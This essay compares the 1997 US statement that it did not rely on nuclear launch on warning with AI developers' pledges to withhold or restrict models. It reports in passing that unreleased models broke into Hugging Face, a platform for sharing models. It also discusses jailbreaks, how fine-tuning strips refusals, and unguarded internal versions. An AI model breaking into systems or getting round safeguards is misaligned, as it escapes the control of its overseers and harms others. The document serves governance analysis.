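# Promising restraint while keeping the capability: the 1997 US statement on launch on warning and AI developers' safety pledges

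## Renouncing a use while keeping the means

A government or company can promise not to use a capability in a certain way and still keep it. Nuclear strategists have argued about such promises for decades. In November 1997 President Bill Clinton signed a secret directive on planning for the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the public summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy Guidance*, the United States would continue not to rely on "launch on warning", which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded, but would keep the ability to respond promptly. The Minuteman missiles, in silos on the northern plains, had remained on hair-trigger alert after the Cold War ended, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a private group that gets government records declassified.

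AI developers now make similar statements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic judged that broad access would help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, dates the first internal use to February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic also gave a small number of partner organisations access for defensive security work. It had given up one use of the model but kept the model itself, along with the staff and computers that run it.

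Strategists call such statements declaratory policy, meaning what a state says in public about what it will and will not do. The term applies equally well to companies. Its counterpart is retained capability, the equipment, plans, people and permissions that would let an actor do what it says it will not do or says it does not rely on doing. An actor that says only that it does not rely on an action has not ruled that action out.

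### Four layers

Both cases have four layers that need to be kept separate. The declared layer is what the actor says publicly. The planned layer is what its people are supposed to do in a given situation under its standing orders and internal rules. The possible layer is what it could do immediately, with the equipment and people it has, if someone in charge decided to. The fourth layer is what it has done.

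Suppose a neighbour keeps a spare key to your house and has always said that she would let herself in if she smelled smoke. After a quarrel, she tells you that she will never come in without phoning first. Her declaration has changed, and her plan may have changed too, if she means it and has told her son, who knows where the key hangs. But she can still open your door until she hands back the key or you change the lock. Whether she has ever come in uninvited is a separate question, and a year without a visit is evidence about her habits, not about whether she can still get in.

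*Joint Pub 1-02* (1998), the edition of the Pentagon's dictionary current in April 1998, defines an intention as an aim to carry out a particular course of action, "as distinct from capability". American officials had faced this distinction since the first Minuteman missiles. During the Kennedy administration, by one witness's account in the records of the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara angrily told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job and Kennedy was president. In the autumn of 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Air Force began putting Minuteman missiles into silos in Montana. The Secretary of the Air Force informed Kennedy that once the first twenty were on normal alert, all of them could be launched within thirty seconds, but that for the time being special safety conditions meant a launch would take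 hours. He was wrong about the delay. Crews could have launched at once, which shows that even the officials responsible for a weapon can misjudge what it can do.

A government can also change its launch plans without changing the weapons. In *No Launch on Warning*, a paper for the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, Phillips proposed a new standing order that missile crews not launch until someone reports a nuclear explosion. The president could still decide while the attacking missiles were in flight, and commanders could send the silos half of the launch code in advance and the rest at the first detonation. The missiles would stay on full alert and could probably launch within a minute of that detonation. Phillips contrasts this with "de-alerting", a physical change that forces a delay between the decision and the launch. Crews might heap earth and rocks on the silo lids, so that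 clearing them takes heavy machinery, or take the batteries out of the rockets. The standing order would create no physical barrier to launching, and Phillips points out that a president could cancel it instantly.

| Layer | Launch on warning | A withheld AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The United States does not rely on it | The developer will not offer the model to the general public |
| Planned | Orders on when crews may launch | Internal rules on who may use the model, and for what |
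| Possible | Missiles, sensors, crews and ready-made war plans that allow a launch before impact | A finished model, computers to run it and staff who know how |
| Done | No president has launched on a warning | Staff and selected partners use the model; the public does not |

Ready-made war plans are in the third row of the table because having one adds to what an actor can do at short notice. An order to follow such a plan belongs in the second row.

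### Launching on warning and riding out an attack

The US military has used the term "launch under attack" in more than one way. *Joint Pub 1-02* defines it as carrying out the nuclear war plan after warning of an attack on the United States and "prior to first impact", although the name suggests a launch after bombs begin to fall. This is the same as launch on warning, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the two terms identical definitions during the Cold War. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles and bombers, used the term more narrowly. Some senior commanders had instructions for acting on authority given in advance, which required them to wait for confirmation of an attack. The command called that delayed reaction launch under attack, according to the National Security Archive.

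The two terms have been defined in other ways too. Phillips describes military spokespeople who said their policy was launch under attack and *not* launch on warning, as though retaliation would wait for an explosion. Under another definition, launch on warning requires an alarm from either radar or satellites, while launch under attack requires alarms from both. An official who denies one policy and affirms the other may therefore have ruled nothing out. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) found both terms so loaded that they used "employ before destruction" instead in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered.

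The alternative to all of these is to ride out an attack, which means absorbing the first strike and retaliating with the forces that survive. Submarines at sea make this feasible because they are very hard to find. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. Missiles in silos have known positions, and they cannot move in time or turn back after launch. Chambers and colleagues attribute the time pressure to these missiles, because American sensors would detect an attack on the silos, the missiles could not escape it, and the command system is fast enough to launch them before the attack lands.

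The time available to launch on warning depends on how long the attacking missiles take to arrive. A long-range missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. In that time, officers must detect the launch, judge whether it is real, bring the president into an emergency conference with his advisers and set out his options. The president must then choose one and identify himself with a code he carries on a card, and the order must go out to the crews. Analysts estimate that this leaves him less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

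The last steps are the quickest. The same briefing quotes Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of the system. By his figures, the war room would execute an order in about a minute, the Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes, and the submarines in fifteen. A president who waits for the first explosions knows that the attack is real, but may by then have lost most of the missiles in silos. If he launches earlier, he can still use them, but he has to rely on sensor readings and other people's judgement of those readings.

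### Weights, safeguards and release

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. Producing the weights takes large amounts of computation and skilled work, but they can be copied like any other file. A developer that promises not to use a finished model in some way normally still has the weights.

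Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can add behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon, and can also remove it again. Such refusals are among a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that keep people from using it in forbidden ways. Some safeguards are in the model's weights and others are in the software and procedures around them, so versions of the same model can differ greatly in what they will do for a user. Anthropic mentions using a "helpful only" version of Claude Mythos Preview, which has no safeguards, in some of its tests. The company later sold two versions with different safeguards as separate products. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Mythos 5 went first to selected partners and was not meant to be safe for general use, while Claude Fable 5, the public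 version, had extra layers of precaution.

General release means that any customer who accepts the terms can use a model. The developer usually runs the model on its own or rented machines and keeps control of the weights, so it can withdraw access. Some developers publish the weights, after which they cannot withdraw access. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, whether or not it has been released. Staff may use it to write software, run experiments or help build its successor.

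The comparison with missiles first fails with internal deployment, because a missile does nothing until somebody launches it, while a company may use a model all day without releasing it to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and around the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal deployment only. By then, an unreleased Anthropic model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The company had acted on a similar view in February, when it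 held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use, in case the model damaged the company's own systems.

A "withheld" model can therefore still be used a great deal, and its developer could choose to use it more. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, observed that Anthropic could in theory have used the software flaws its model had found, and credited the company with refusing that power. No public rule had barred Anthropic from using them.

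Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, then in its third version. Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview did not come from this policy, which suggests that the company could have reversed the decision without breaking the policy.

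### Two questions

Outsiders cannot easily verify the declaration while the capability stays. Russian analysts can count American silos on satellite photographs, but they cannot check a standing order that way. Phillips accepts that an adversary could never be sure his proposed order was in force, and he counts this in its favour, since nobody could plan a surprise attack that relied on the United States waiting to launch. That may be good strategy, but it is odd for a promise to work best when the other side partly doubts it. Outsiders can check even less with AI. They can see which models a company sells, but they learn what its staff run on its own machines, and with which safeguards, mostly from the company or from people who leak.

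The doubt that remains could make rivals either safer or more dangerous. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the arms talks with the Soviet Union in 1970, acknowledged in documents held by the National Security Archive that Soviet uncertainty about an American launch on warning could have "some deterrent value". On balance, however, he thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy was the greater danger, and he tried to correct it.

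The disagreement has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed. Chambers and colleagues hold that a prompt-launch option makes an attacker's planning harder and an attack less likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, fears that such options will lead someone to decide hastily after a false alarm. An AI company that thinks a competitor could abandon its restraint at any time might hold back its own model to avoid provoking that, or it might release the model sooner.

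## What the United States said in 1997 and what it kept

President Clinton's new guidance on nuclear weapons, Presidential Decision Directive 60 (PDD-60), became public on December 7, 1997, when the *Washington Post* reported that he had signed it the month before. Robert Bell, who handled defence policy and arms control on the National Security Council staff, confirmed the substance to reporters by telephone. He said the main change was that the Pentagon no longer had orders to be able to fight and win a protracted nuclear war, in remarks reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Drops Doctrinal Committment to Winning Protracted Nuclear War* (1997). Launch on warning was a side issue that day. The Associated Press's *Clinton decides U.S. could go nuclear against chemical, biological attackers* (1997) led with the prospect of a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack.

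The administration had a practical reason for the rewrite. *Clinton Issues New Guidelines on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Doctrine* (Cerniello, 1997), an article in *Arms Control Today*, reports that early in 1997 General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Clinton the military could not carry out the guidance Ronald Reagan had signed in 1981 if it shrank to the 2,000 to 2,500 deployed strategic warheads under discussion with Russia. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists gave a less flattering account. He told the Associated Press that "the colonels and lieutenant colonels" had already worked out what they wanted to do and that the White House was catching up with them.

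The directive is four pages long, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *New U.S. Guidelines on Nuclear Warfare Should Be Released to the Public*, and the government kept it secret. The sentence usually quoted on launch on warning comes from Edward Warner (1998), an assistant secretary of defense, who described the directive to a Senate subcommittee on March 31, 1998. He said the United States did not rely on launch on warning but could respond promptly to any attack, "thus complicating an adversary's calculations". The Federation of American Scientists' summary repeats Warner's paragraph almost word for word.

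So the public wording is one department's paraphrase, written for Congress four months after Clinton signed, and outsiders cannot compare it with the original. At least the word "rely" probably came from the text Clinton signed, because Bell also used it and it appears in Reagan's 1981 directive, which the government has since declassified in part.

In its editorial *One Step Forward*, the Arms Control Association welcomed the directive but warned that the fine print might contain "troublesome features", and asked Clinton to clarify the doctrine. Bell came closest to providing that clarification.

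### Bell's three claims

In an interview on December 23, Bell objected to press reports that the directive "still allows" the United States to launch on warning. According to Cerniello, Bell said the directive told the armed forces to keep arranging their forces so as not to rely on launch on warning, which meant being able to absorb a nuclear strike and still have enough left to deter. Bell also said that the United States had always had the "technical capability" to launch on warning but had chosen not to adopt the practice. He added that American policy was to confirm a nuclear attack "with actual detonations before retaliating".

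The United States does not rely on launch on warning if the forces that survive an attack could still inflict what Warner called "unacceptable damage". He testified that the country had 550 long-range missiles in silos and 18 submarines with 24 missiles each. If an attack destroyed every silo, the submarines could still carry up to 432 missiles, less those on boats caught in port, and each missile could carry several warheads. A government with that reserve can truthfully say that it does not rely on launching the silo missiles early, and the statement would still be true if a president launched them early anyway because of a sensor reading.

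The same directive reaffirmed a promise about conduct, so officials knew how to write one. Bell (1998) described this policy on first use in *Strategic Agreements and the CTB Treaty*, a speech to the Arms Control Association that February. The United States would not use nuclear weapons first unless the attacker had nuclear weapons, was not in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar agreement, or was attacking in alliance with a nuclear power. These exceptions are wide, and Bell admitted that the policy was not a categorical renunciation, but it is still a promise not to do something. Warner's sentence on launch on warning has no exceptions because it rules nothing out.

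Only Bell's claim about waiting for detonations, a single sentence in one interview, comes close to a promise of non-use. A president who followed it would let the first warheads land. Bell later used weaker words. On January 6, 1998, he told a television interviewer that the United States needed a force able to absorb a first strike "rather than have to launch on warning". In the February speech he described a posture that was "not dependent on a launch-on-warning planning assumption". He said enough forces would survive for the country to confirm a detonation on American soil before it had to decide on retaliation. Both statements describe an ability to wait rather than a commitment to do so. Warner's testimony a month later, the most formal of these statements, does not mention waiting for a detonation.

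### The equipment and the law

The United States kept all its means of prompt launch after the directive, some of them because Congress required it. A defence law that Clinton signed in the same month required the country to keep 500 Minuteman missiles, 50 of the larger MX missiles, 18 missile submarines and 71 B-52 bombers until the Russian parliament ratified START II, a treaty to cut both arsenals. Bell was not sure that the president could slow down the launch of the missiles on his own authority. He said lawyers would have to decide whether doing so counted as preparing to retire them, which the law forbade.

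The United States had relaxed some of its Cold War practices. In 1991 it took its bombers off alert, and in 1994 it agreed with Russia that neither side would keep its long-range missiles aimed at the other from day to day. The 1994 agreement changed where a missile launched by mistake would land, but crews could still launch. Bombers can turn back, so they were the only part of the force that the president could have launched on a warning without committing to an attack. The silo missiles, which cannot be recalled, stayed on alert.

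The warning equipment was much older than the directive. Radars had given about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack since the early 1960s. In the early 1970s the Air Force added satellites that detect missiles as they are launched, which increased the notice of a Soviet long-range missile attack to nearly half an hour. The critic Bruce Blair served on a Minuteman launch crew from 1972 to 1974, as the satellites came into service. He told the National Security Archive that he practised launching on warning a hundred times.

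Estimates of how fast crews could act varied considerably. A 1970s study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed eleven minutes for crews to receive, check and carry out the order, and four more for decoding and sending it. Blair considered this out of date and put the launch at three minutes at most. In a 1975 RAND report, the missiles reached high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Any of these estimates would leave a president some time to decide if the attack came from Soviet territory, but a missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in fifteen minutes, the same as McDonnell Douglas's total, which would leave no time.

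### A plan on the shelf

Satellites and fast crews allow a president to improvise an early launch. In 1979 the United States also wrote a plan for such a launch, which set the targets, weapons and timing in advance.

The year before, Pentagon analysts had studied whether "launch under attack" could make up for the growing vulnerability of the silos. Their report, which the National Security Archive obtained, apparently treated the ability to launch on warning as already operational. The analysts thought a credible ability to do so could make Soviet leaders very uncertain about striking first. But they rejected launch under attack as a way of protecting the missile force, partly because of the pressure on the president. He could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". This is the idea behind "not rely", almost twenty years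 before Warner's testimony.

A review of war plans then recommended a special launch-under-attack option using only silo missiles. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, advanced the recommendation on the understanding that the option was "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and no substitute for making the missiles harder to destroy. It was supposed to be ready in 1981 or 1982. Planners put a Minuteman-only option into the national war plan on October 1, 1979.

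William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House staff, was dismayed to find the launch-under-attack option in the war plan. He wrote that its targets were "empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets". He asked his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have Brown withdraw it, but Brzezinski probably never passed the memo on. Meanwhile Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that a launch under attack would have to include bombers and submarines to achieve the war plan's aims. During the 1980s planners expanded the option accordingly and reclassified it from a selective attack to a major one.

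### Before the first impact, or after it

The Pentagon dictionary defines a launch under attack as one that comes "prior to first impact". Bell had said in December that the United States would confirm actual detonations before launching. These two statements need to be reconciled, because a launch that waits for confirmed detonations would come after the first impact.

Perhaps Bell meant that officials expected a president to wait by default, and that the war plan included the option to launch on warning in case a president decided otherwise. That would fit Warner's sentence, which pairs "not rely" with a prompt response.

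Or Bell meant that the forces were able to wait, and put it too strongly. His wording in January and February supports this.

The order in which warheads arrive allows a different explanation. In a large attack, missiles from submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases or command posts well before missiles from Russia reached the silos. A president could then wait for a confirmed detonation and still launch most of the Minutemen. Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" in a narrower sense that was close to this. Bell's sentence would then be true, but it would rule out much less than it seems to. However, this explanation doesn't fit the Joint Chiefs' own definition, which covers only launches before the first impact.

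The dictionary entry was probably not out of date. In 2013, as described below, President Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning, which suggests that the option was still part of the plan.

The first two readings fit the record best, and they differ little in practice. The United States had built forces that let a president wait before launching, and officials hoped and expected that he would. Bell's "policy" probably described that expectation. But the United States kept its plan for launching on warning, and nobody has produced an order that would have stopped a president from launching sooner.

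### An old formula

American officials had separated the capability from the policy long before Clinton. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to pin down the Minuteman missiles. They concluded that a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", though they expected the political objections to weaken. Two years later Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, said he hoped no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy. By Blair's account, the missile force and its command system were already geared to launching on warning in the early 1970s. Laird's hope and Blair's training drills don't strictly contradict each other, because Laird was talking about what the country would choose to do, while the drills were preparing it to be able to launch on warning.

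Several advisers wanted this combination. Harold Brown, then a member of the American delegation at the arms talks, recommended a launch-on-warning capability to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, but did not necessarily want a "doctrine". The RAND analysts of 1975 wanted this capability for its deterrent value but advised against announcing it because they expected fierce opposition.

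Launch on warning came up at the National Security Council in December 1975. Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, objected that it was accident-prone. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials were more interested in keeping Moscow from knowing whether the United States had such a policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it did the United States no harm to "appear irrational to the Soviets" on this point.

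The Air Force meanwhile proposed launching a Minuteman from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to data from a warning satellite. The demonstration was meant to "add credibility" to official statements that the country had the capability. Wallace Henderson, the official who backed the plan in writing, thought its one drawback was that it might revive "emotional responses in Congress". Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, cancelled it, perhaps for that reason. Officials wanted Soviet planners to think that an early launch was quite possible, but they did not want Congress to dwell on that possibility. A vague public position served both purposes, while the demonstration would have served only the first.

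In Presidential Directive 59, issued in 1980, President Jimmy Carter stated that launch on warning was not American "policy" but required the military to have "pre-planned options" for launching vulnerable silo missiles on warning. President Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive, NSDD-13, made it policy not "to rely on" launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". It also required bombers to be ready to take off on warning. The National Security Archive reads Reagan's directive as apparently forbidding a launch of silo missiles on warning, but not a launch under attack, which the war plan provided for. The Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically, so that distinction would have been hard to apply with missiles in the air.

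PDD-60 replaced NSDD-13 but changed little about launch on warning. Clinton's officials removed the language about winning a nuclear war. They kept a sentence that said the United States did not rely on launch on warning, but left the enemy unsure whether it would do so. The public version omits the word "irrevocable". Warner read that version aloud in the Senate, while Reagan's remained secret until 2018.

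The second half of the sentence did not depend on whether an early launch would have worked. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts examined whether the command system could carry out a launch under attack. They found the prospects poor, whether the attack was a surprise or American forces were already on high alert. In one scenario, the attacks on command posts and communications came 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedure would have made it possible to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. The analysts rated the chance of "assured execution" as "extremely low".

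The United States therefore could not have relied on the option when Reagan issued his directive. The finding also undercuts Bell's remark that the technical capability had "always" existed. In 1981 the country had the missiles, the sensors and the plan, but it lacked a dependable way to get the president's order to crews under attack. The Reagan administration spent heavily on command systems in the following years, partly to fix this. Soviet planners could not run the same study from the inside, so they had to assume that the Americans might be able to use the option.

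### Blair and Bell on television

Blair and Bell discussed the new directive on the public television programme *NewsHour* on January 6, 1998, and Disarmament Diplomacy published the transcript as *Interview on US Nuclear Presidential Policy Directive* (1998). When the interviewer asked whether the administration had gone far enough, Blair said that it had "rhetorically", but that "none of this rhetoric really changes the operational situation on the ground". In his view, the guidance continued the Cold War practice of keeping thousands of weapons on each side aimed at the other and ready for immediate launch. He added that the United States now posed a stronger threat to Russia's nuclear forces than it had under the old doctrine of fighting and winning a nuclear war, because the balance had shifted so far in its favour.

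The interviewer asked Bell why the missiles had to be on hair-trigger alert. "I don't think we're in a hair-trigger posture," Bell said. He argued that the best way to take a weapon off alert was to destroy it, and that the government was doing so. Blair praised the arms reductions but objected that they would take many years. He wanted steps within months that would make a launch take longer.

Blair had the stronger argument about operations, as Bell's own words help to show. Two weeks earlier Bell had insisted that the directive made "no change" to policy on launch on warning. He meant this as reassurance, but it also conceded Blair's point. On television he disputed the phrase "hair-trigger" but not that crews could launch within minutes. Blair did overstate one detail, since by the official account the two countries had stopped routinely aiming their missiles at each other in 1994.

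Other critics, including the Federation of American Scientists, agreed with him. In its newsletter that winter, under the headline *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998), the Federation complained that the forces still emphasised Russian targets that had to be hit quickly, a posture it argued would suit either a first strike or a launch on warning. Even the Arms Control Association, which liked the directive, doubted that any wording could change deterrence much. It called deterrence "a fact of life" for as long as the weapons exist, because a hostile leader has to take account of the arsenal whatever its owner has announced.

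### The wording since 1997

The formula remained in place after Clinton left office, although two of his successors had criticised the posture as candidates. In May 2000 George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of a warning an unnecessary vestige of the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2001). As president he did not change it. In 2005 the Pentagon's draft of a new nuclear doctrine required forces in a "strong and visible state of readiness", able to respond swiftly to an attack without notice. The Arms Control Association's *The Role of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* quotes another passage from the draft, on making the outcome of a war "so uncertain and dangerous" in an adversary's estimation that it would have no incentive to attack. Reagan's 1981 directive used the same phrase for the same purpose, and the Pentagon was still using it some fourteen years after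 the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

Obama had promised in his campaign to work with Russia to take weapons off hair-trigger alert, but his first review of nuclear policy, in 2010, kept the forces at their existing readiness. When he issued new guidance in June 2013, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Strategy of the United States* (2013) called a surprise attack that could disarm the country "exceedingly remote", so the president directed the Pentagon to "examine and reduce" the role of launch under attack in its planning. The document's next sentence states that the United States "will retain a launch under attack capability".

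The Pentagon's report to Congress put the order more cautiously. The department was to "examine further options to reduce" that role, while keeping the ability to launch under attack "if directed". This is weaker than an order to reduce the role, and the public cannot tell which version the planners followed. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* quotes the passage and describes how presidential guidance reaches the war plan. The defense secretary turns the guidance into more detailed instructions, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns those into planning orders, and the command in charge of the weapons then revises its plan. This can take years, so a president may announce a restriction well before it affects what the crews would do.

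Obama's officials were still more candid in the 2013 text than Warner had been. Warner said the United States did not rely on launch on warning and promised a "prompt" response, but he did not name the option that would provide it. The officials used the option's military name and said they were keeping it.

In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration repeated both parts of the 1997 statement. The United States keeps the capability to launch during a nuclear attack, but does not rely on launching under attack to make its response credible, since its forces can withstand a first strike. The review improved on the 1997 wording by using "launch under attack" for what the United States does not rely on, so the department could no longer deny launch on warning while affirming launch under attack. It still made no promise to wait. Trachtenberg (2022),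 a Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, wrote in *Proceedings December 2022* that the review's rejection of calls to take the silo missiles off alert was a welcome continuity with earlier policy. The review also backed a new missile, the Sentinel, to replace the Minuteman and keep 400 missiles on alert, as the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* explains.

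The second Trump administration will not produce a comparable document, at least for now. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on March 3, 2026, that the administration would not conduct a formal review. He thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. That policy dates from 2018, when the first Trump administration said it would keep part of the force on daily alert and retain the option of launching it promptly.

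American officials are less trusting when another country combines a pledge with the ability to launch quickly. In testimony to the House of Representatives in April 2026, Gebara (2026) described China as moving towards a launch-on-warning posture. He warned that this posture and China's growing arsenal would give Chinese leaders "new options for nuclear coercion", despite their stated policy of never using nuclear weapons first. On paper, China's pledge is much stronger than the American statement because it is a promise about conduct, but Gebara gave more weight to what Chinese forces were becoming able to do.

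The table sets the American position of early 1998 beside the one that the 2022 review left in place.

| Layer | Early 1998 | After the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | No reliance on launch on warning; a prompt response remains possible. Bell alone adds that policy is to await detonations | No reliance on launch under attack; the capability remains |
| Planned | A launch-under-attack option, first written in 1979 and later widened | Launch under attack still available, after Obama's 2013 order to reduce its role |
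| Possible | 550 silo missiles, warning satellites and radars, and crews able to launch within minutes of an order | A silo force on alert, with plans for a new missile to keep 400 ready |

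## What AI developers promise and what they stay able to do

Unlike the 1997 US statement, which ruled nothing out, AI developers' pledges usually rule something out, though often only for a few weeks or while some condition holds. A developer may promise not to train a more capable model, not to release one it has finished, not to use a model for some purpose inside the company, or not to serve certain customers or allow certain uses. What it can still do depends on which of these it has promised.

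### Training

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, contains a pledge about training that applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, and it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this".

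"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Even a doubling of that kind may not meet the standard, because Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. If AI's share of progress grew while other sources ran out, the overall pace might stay level, and Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count this as crossing the threshold. The pledge could therefore remain inactive even while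 AI greatly speeds up the research.

A developer that stops training a new model keeps its computers, data, code, staff and the weights of its earlier models. It can go on fine-tuning those models, unless the pledge covers that too, and it can use the chips that would have trained the new model to run existing ones for customers or research. Still, a developer gives up more under this kind of pledge than under the others, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist, and a developer that changes its mind has to finish training the model before it can use it.

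### Release

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a current example of a pledge about release. He wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", meaning models at the leading edge of capability (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

A developer that withholds a finished model from the public can still run it for staff and partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. To release the model generally, the developer must decide to do so and have enough computers to serve the customers.

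A promise to withhold an unguarded model also depends on the safeguards on its public version. Claude Fable is the guarded, public counterpart of Claude Mythos 5, which its developer has promised to withhold. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, Fable could pose national security risks too if users can easily "jailbreak" it, meaning get round its safeguards.

### Internal use

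In his essay of November 30, Amodei also pledges that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. Häggström (2026) quotes the pledge in full in a critical reply, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

In this case, the developer keeps the full capability it has promised not to use. The model is finished and may already be running, perhaps for the same people who would use it for the forbidden purpose. Only an internal rule or a permission setting blocks that use while allowing others.

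Published frameworks give internal use less attention than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases internally", where the risk is that someone or something bypasses oversight mechanisms. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly. Staff may have been using the model for some time before Anthropic makes that determination, so the public could learn of it well over a month after internal use began.

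### Customers and uses

Anthropic promises in its policy that "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections." ASL-3 is its name for a set of safeguards that includes measures to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The safeguards also include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", so Anthropic keeps the power to exempt some users from the blocking it promises.

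There are good reasons for such exceptions. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that the classifiers would refuse to everyone else. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans, which it called non-binding, to judge potential partners by their trustworthiness and by how beneficial their work was (Anthropic 2026). But the company makes that judgement itself, and outsiders who see the public product refuse a request cannot tell who is allowed an answer.

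Anthropic also refuses to let governments use its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai discuss these limits alongside the company's close ties to the US military. Anthropic introduced a series of Claude models for national security customers in June 2025. Under a Pentagon contract the next month, Claude became the first frontier model authorised to run on the government's classified networks. Its customers use it for intelligence analysis, among other things, and a model that can sort through foreign intelligence can presumably also sort through data on Americans. The limit on surveillance depends on the terms of a contract and on whatever refusals Anthropic has trained into the model. Very few people could see a breach on a classified network.

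### Why developers keep unguarded versions

Further training can remove a model's refusals, so a developer that has the weights can always make a version that doesn't refuse. Most serious developers would want one anyway, because they need it for safety work.

When a model refuses to tell a tester how to make a pathogen, the tester still does not know whether the model knows the answer. That matters because a thief who stole the weights could remove the refusals, and because some users will find a jailbreak. Anthropic's policy therefore aims to protect against "stolen or modified model weights" for the more dangerous capabilities, and since 2024 the company has asked that its tests match the efforts it expects from adversaries. But Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.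 Omissions like these make a model look safer than it is, though the company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

Developers also need unguarded versions of their models to build safeguards. To test a classifier, they have to see what it does when the model does not refuse, because a broken classifier and a working one look the same if the model declines every dangerous request.

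A company that destroyed its unguarded versions would therefore know less about its models and might sell them with worse protection. It would also gain little, since it could make new unguarded versions from the weights. The nuclear comparison fails here, because the Air Force could switch off every missile and still study how to prevent an accidental launch just as well.

A developer can instead restrict who may use the unguarded version. Anthropic's 2024 plans would end standing access to the weights. An employee would need a justification and someone else's approval to get temporary access, with as few permissions as possible. Its current policy goes further for models that can automate research, recommending that developers account for internal tools "less restricted than product surfaces" and prevent staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on use.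 However, these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, decide whether the company's assessment of its risks is adequate and whether development may go ahead. The recommendation would restrain one of these two, among others.

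### The announcements of November 30, 2026

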